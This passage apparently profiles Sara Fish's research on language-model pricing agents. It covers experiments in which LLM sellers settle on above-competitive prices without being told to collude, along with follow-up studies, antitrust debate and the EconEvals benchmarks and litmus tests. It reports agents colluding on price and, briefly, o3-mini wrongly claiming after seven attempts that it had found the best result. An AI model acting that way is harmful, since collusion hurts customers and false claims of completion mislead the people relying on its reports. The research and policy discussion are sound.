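Later experiments by other groups give mixed results. Neves and Bussmann (2026), in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, also found that two language-model sellers settled on prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. The language of the simulation, English or Portuguese, affected the outcome. Bagaria, Wai and colleagues, in *Experimental Evidence on How Gen AI Pricing Agents Compete—or Collude*, found no sustained collusion in a test for the consultancy Keystone with OpenAI's GPT-4o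 and o3-mini. They describe their results as small in scale and conclude that the risk depends heavily on how sophisticated the agents are and how often they interact.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed follow-up. In Fish's main experiment, both firms used the same agent, whereas real competitors are likely to use different software, data and goals. Keppo and colleagues used a market with the same competitive and monopoly prices as Fish's, and agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. They ran each set-up ten times, for up to 1,000 periods.

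| Sellers | Average price | Increase over 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient agent, one interested only in current profit | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one without data on its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model | 1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 36% |
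| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 3% |

The first row, which used a different company's model, closely matches the GPT-5.2 result. Most differences between the sellers weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model tended to lead on price and the smaller one to follow.

Two agents whose only objective was current profit charged 1.47, the competitive price. Fish and colleagues' discounting prompt may therefore have failed because it expressed a preference for earlier profit without specifying its strength.

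Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion breaks down with five sellers, but their figures may overstate the change. They compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but competitive prices fall as more sellers enter. If the rest of the demand formula stays the same, the competitive price for five sellers is about 1.31, and a price of 1.51 would still be about 15% above that.

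All these experiments use simple simulated markets. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out many real-world complications and covers only one length of time. Real sellers also face new competitors and changing costs, and managers can override the software. The experiments show that language models can reach high prices on their own, but not how often this happens in real markets.

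### Antitrust policy

The 2024 paper describes how collusion could arise between merchants who do nothing obviously wrong. Each merchant describes the market to a language model, asks it to focus on long-term revenue and lets it set prices. A cautious merchant might first ask the model whether it would collude. When the authors asked GPT-4 this, it answered that it would not and that price fixing was illegal. Prices could still rise without any merchant intending it or knowing why.

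The authors ask whether the law should require or forbid certain phrases in prompts, and how firms should monitor the "strategic intentions" of their pricing software, but they do not propose answers. Their results suggest that rules about wording would be hard to write, since P1 sounds harmless but led to higher prices than P2.

Fish and her co-authors have also become more cautious about the case for regulation. In the abstract of the paper's first version, they referred to a "need for antitrust regulation" of algorithmic pricing and wrote that the agents "autonomously collude". By May 2025, they wrote instead that the agents "reach supracompetitive prices and profits" and that the findings reveal challenges for "any future regulation". The newer wording leaves open whether more regulation is necessary. The 2026 version still uses the term autonomous algorithmic collusion in its discussion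 of GPT-5.2.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer discuss the wider question of coordination between AI agents in *Navigating the Space Between Collision and Collusion*, an article in the June 2025 issue of *TechREG Chronicle*, published by Competition Policy International. They argue that AI agents will often need to coordinate to work well together, but that in some settings this harms everyone else.

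In the same issue, Steptoe lawyers Suarez, Berger and colleagues (2025) discuss a different route to high prices in *Agentic AI*. They imagine five manufacturers that all ask the same AI agent for pricing advice. The agent could use each company's confidential information to advise the others without their knowledge. US authorities made a similar allegation about rental software in their case against RealPage. Fish's experiments raise a harder legal problem because the two agents share no confidential data, and it is unclear what would count as an agreement between their owners. Suarez and colleagues expect disputes over how "intent" and "agreement" apply to autonomous agents.

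Keppo and colleagues suggest limiting the data that competitors share and encouraging firms to use different kinds of algorithms. They also found that agents respond to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. A firm could add such instructions to its prompts without waiting for new rules.

The UK Competition and Markets Authority, in *AI and collusion* (2026), lists Fish and colleagues' paper among the studies that support concern about algorithmic collusion. It separates these theoretical and simulated results from the few studies of real markets, and it doesn't describe any of the latter as involving language models. Emanuele Tarantino, the European Commission's chief competition economist, said the risk of AI agents colluding on their own initiative calls for "serious reflections" by enforcers, according to MLex's *AI agents need close antitrust attention, EU's chief competition economist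 says*.

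## Economic tests for AI agents and views on delegation

The pricing experiments address part of a broader question about what happens when people hand decisions over to AI. Fish discussed this question on 23 April 2025 in a talk at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. The talk is the fullest public account of how Fish frames the research. There appears to be no other talk, interview or essay from 2025 or 2026 in which Fish alone discusses AI risk or policy. The slides list Shorrer and Gonczarowski as co-authors, so the views in them are not only Fish's.

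### Working with AI and delegating to it

In the talk, Fish and colleagues distinguish working with AI from delegating to it. People who work with AI stay involved in each decision. A manager might choose from an AI's shortlist of job applicants, or a doctor might check an AI's diagnosis. The aim is for the person and the AI to do better together than either would alone, and making the AI easier to understand can help.

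People who delegate to an AI let it decide, so what matters is whether it does the job better than a person would. That could mean faster, more cheaply, to a higher standard or more reliably. According to the slides, delegation therefore does not require an AI to be explainable. For example, a shopkeeper can let an agent set prices without knowing how it chooses them, as long as profits rise.

Fish and colleagues call this a "double-edged sword" because it makes AI easier to adopt but may introduce risks. Their pricing results are a good example. Profits might rise because the agent responds well to the market, or because it and a rival's agent have both stopped competing. The shopkeeper cannot tell which from the profits alone. Explanations may therefore be important for checking an agent's work even if people don't need them to delegate it.

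Another risk arises when many people delegate to the same model. Fish quoted a warning from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that if banks all consult the model on economic risks, their decisions could unintentionally become correlated and the financial system could become less stable.

Some failures in early experiments in 2023 were much simpler. GPT-4 once gave its price as the letter C. Another time, it broke off mid-sentence while saving notes on its pricing strategy and produced an invented error message. A person checking each decision would catch these mistakes, but someone who had fully delegated the task might not.

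The slides list three ways to explain an agent's behavior: studying its actions, reading its written reasoning and examining the model's internals. The team could not examine the internals of the leading commercial models, so it relied on the other two. Fish and colleagues suggest that written reasoning is often a good guide to the internals, and quote OpenAI's view that it lets people observe a model's thinking "in a legible way". The implantation test in the pricing study was a partial check on that claim.

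The talk ended with an admission about the pricing agents: "we don't know how to prompt them in a way that eliminates collusion." Keppo and colleagues later got more encouraging results with explicit instructions, but they tested only one simulated market. A firm that benefits from high prices also has little reason to tell its agent not to collude.

### Three benchmarks

The second half of the talk covered a project that tests agents on a wider range of economic decisions. *EconEvals* (2025), which Fish wrote with Julia Shephard, Minkai Li, Shorrer and Gonczarowski, introduces both benchmarks, which measure how well an agent does a task, and litmus tests, which measure its tendencies when a choice has no correct answer. The project had a slot at a Kempner Institute event in March 2025 and was later a poster at an ICML workshop on multi-agent systems.

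The team chose economic tasks partly because they could help predict where businesses will adopt AI. Such tasks also require an agent to act under uncertainty, form beliefs about its surroundings and balance conflicting goals. The earlier monopoly test, in which only GPT-4 found the best price, already worked as a simple benchmark.

Good benchmarks are expensive to make, and models can soon master them. Fish and colleagues cite Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by researchers. Its organisers spent $500,000 on prizes alone. EconEvals avoids much of this cost because a program generates the tasks and can make them larger as models improve.

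Each run lasts 100 periods. At the start, the agent does not know how its environment works, so it has to learn by trying things and looking at the results.

| Benchmark | What the agent does each period | What it learns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Buys equipment within a budget | How useful the purchase was | Best result of the run, as a share of the best possible |
| Scheduling | Matches workers to tasks | Problems with the schedule | Reduction in problems in the final schedule, compared with random matching |
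| Pricing | Sets the price of one or more products | The resulting profit | Profit over the last 50 periods, as a share of the most possible |

In the procurement task, the agent knows the prices but not the quality of each item or how well the items work together. Suppose it has $4 to spend. One offer costs $1 and includes one unit of A and two of B, while another costs $2 and includes one unit of C. The agent can spend the full $4 on four of the first offer, two of the second, or two of the first and one of the second. It could try all three, but the number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of offers. With seven offers, each of which the agent can either take or leave, there are 128 plans before ruling out those that exceed the budget, which is more than the agent can try in the 100 periods.

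In the scheduling test, the agent cannot see the preferences involved. A problem might be a worker and a task that would be better matched with each other than with their current partners. If a random schedule has 20 problems on average and the agent's final schedule has five, the score is 1 − 5/20, or 75%. A schedule with no problems scores 100%, and one no better than random scores zero.

The scoring rules reward different approaches to experimenting. In procurement, only the best result counts, so a bad purchase just uses up one of the agent's 100 attempts. A scheduling agent can also experiment freely, but has to return to a good schedule by the end. In pricing, mistakes in the first 50 periods don't count, but every later one lowers the score. The pricing environment also keeps changing, so an agent that settles on a price early and stops learning may do badly.

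### One period of the pricing task

Each period of the pricing benchmark is a single chat in which the agent works by calling six software tools. Its system prompt, or standing instructions, gives it the job of making pricing decisions for a user and the goal of maximising that user's profits. The agent can look up past pricing data, the list of products and the number of the current attempt. It can also read its old notes, write new ones and set prices.

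In a typical period, the agent might look up the products and their past prices and profits, read a note from an earlier period about a price increase to test, compare that plan with the latest profits and write a new note. It then sets its prices, which ends the chat. The program calculates the profit and starts the next period with a new chat.

In the earlier pricing experiments, the prompt included this information, but in EconEvals the agent has to decide what to look up. It can therefore fail by ignoring useful information as well as by misreading it.

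In the pricing task, an agent has 100 periods to work out prices for one product at the basic level, four at the medium level and ten at the hard level. The other two benchmarks also become harder through larger sets of choices.

### Early results and the newer version

The first results, from early 2025, compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, with 12 runs for each pricing test. The three models' scores differed clearly, especially in procurement and scheduling, and the models scored lower on the harder versions.

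The team also tried o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, on the medium and hard procurement tasks. Its scores were slightly higher than those of the other models, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its main weakness was exploring too little, even though the system prompt explicitly asked for extensive exploration. In one run, after seven of its 100 attempts, it wrote that it had already found the best result, and its final score was only 18%.

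All four models are now old, so their results are weak evidence about current agents. The February 2026 version of Fish and colleagues' paper covers eight models on the benchmarks and 16 on the litmus tests. The o3-mini result is still useful because it shows that a low benchmark score can come from giving up early, which is probably easier to fix than being unable to work out a good plan.

### Three litmus tests

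Fish and colleagues argue that there is no objectively correct choice between $100 for certain and a 50% chance of $250, or between $100 now and $110 in a year. They argue that it is still useful to know which option a model tends to choose, and a litmus test is meant to show this. A person who delegates a decision without mentioning risk or timing leaves the model to decide how to weigh them.

The project has three litmus tests:

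- **Efficiency or equality:** an agent assigns tasks to workers and has to balance the company's revenue against equal pay.
- **Patience or impatience:** a model chooses between money now and more money later.
- **Collusion or competition:** several agents set prices in the same market, and the test measures how far they stay above the competitive level.

The patience test involves only a single question to the model. The other two tests use agents with tools and notes, like the agents in the benchmarks.

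In an invented example of the conflict in the first test, a company has four tasks and pays $3 for each. Ana brings in $10 of revenue per task and Ben brings in $6.

| Tasks for Ana | Tasks for Ben | Revenue | Difference in pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | $40 | $12 |
| 3 | 1 | $36 | $6 |
| 2 | 2 | $32 | None |

Giving Ana all the work brings in the most revenue, while splitting it evenly makes pay equal. The litmus score runs from 0 (most equal) to 1 (most efficient). In the early results, GPT-4o's choices favored equality more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did. A manager who switched from one model to the other could therefore unintentionally change how the company divides work.

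The claim that there is no correct answer depends on the model knowing so little. If a user's savings earn 5% a year and the user is sure to receive the money, waiting for $110 is better than taking $100 now. The claim is also harder to accept for collusion, because high prices may suit sellers but hurt customers, and a competition authority would not regard high and low prices as equally good. The test measures how an agent behaves but does not settle whose interests the agent should serve.

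### Whether a leaning is a preference

An agent's litmus score could reflect poor ability instead of a deliberate choice. Suppose an agent in the example above flips a coin to assign each task. Revenue averages $32, the same as with an even split, but the average difference in pay is $4.50. The agent has achieved neither high revenue nor equal pay, yet its score might look like a compromise between them.

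To rule this out, Fish and colleagues run the efficiency test in three versions. In one the agent has only to maximise revenue, and in another only to make pay equal. In the third, the litmus test itself, they give it both goals and tell it that they conflict. If an agent can achieve each goal separately, the team interprets its behaviour in the combined test as a deliberate "choice" about how to balance them.

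In the April 2025 talk, the reliability score was the result of the two single-goal tests. The newer version of Fish and colleagues' paper calls that result a competency score and uses "reliability score" for a measure of whether the model behaves consistently. The distinction matters because an agent could be fully able to pursue either goal and still balance them differently from one run to the next.

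A consistent result in one test would not show that a model has a stable preference in the way a person might. A model that chooses equal pay at work might not divide an inheritance equally. Wording also matters. In the team's pricing experiments, two similar prompts led to quite different prices.

In the talk, Fish and colleagues called it an "ongoing research question" whether models have consistent preferences across different subjects, and said their tests aim to measure such tendencies to the extent that they exist. A litmus score is therefore best understood as a measure of what a model does in a particular setting, and predicting what it would do elsewhere would require more evidence. Fish and colleagues also gave a practical reason for testing models in their default state: most people use a model's standard personality and do not write careful instructions about its values. The default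 matters for those users even if a different prompt could change it.

### Contributions to large joint studies

Fish has also made small contributions to three much larger projects, which Fish lists as "crowd science". One is Humanity's Last Exam, whose organisers accepted three of Fish's questions, one of which was among the 550 that won prizes.

Another is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which studies whether changing the order of social media posts can reduce affective polarisation, people's dislike of those on the other political side. Fish was on a team that submitted a ranking algorithm, and the organisers chose it as one of three to test from 21 entries.

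The remaining project is closely related to the distinction between collaboration and delegation. It compares how well human-only, AI-assisted and AI-led teams check whether the published results of quantitative social science studies are reproducible. Fish helped gather the data.
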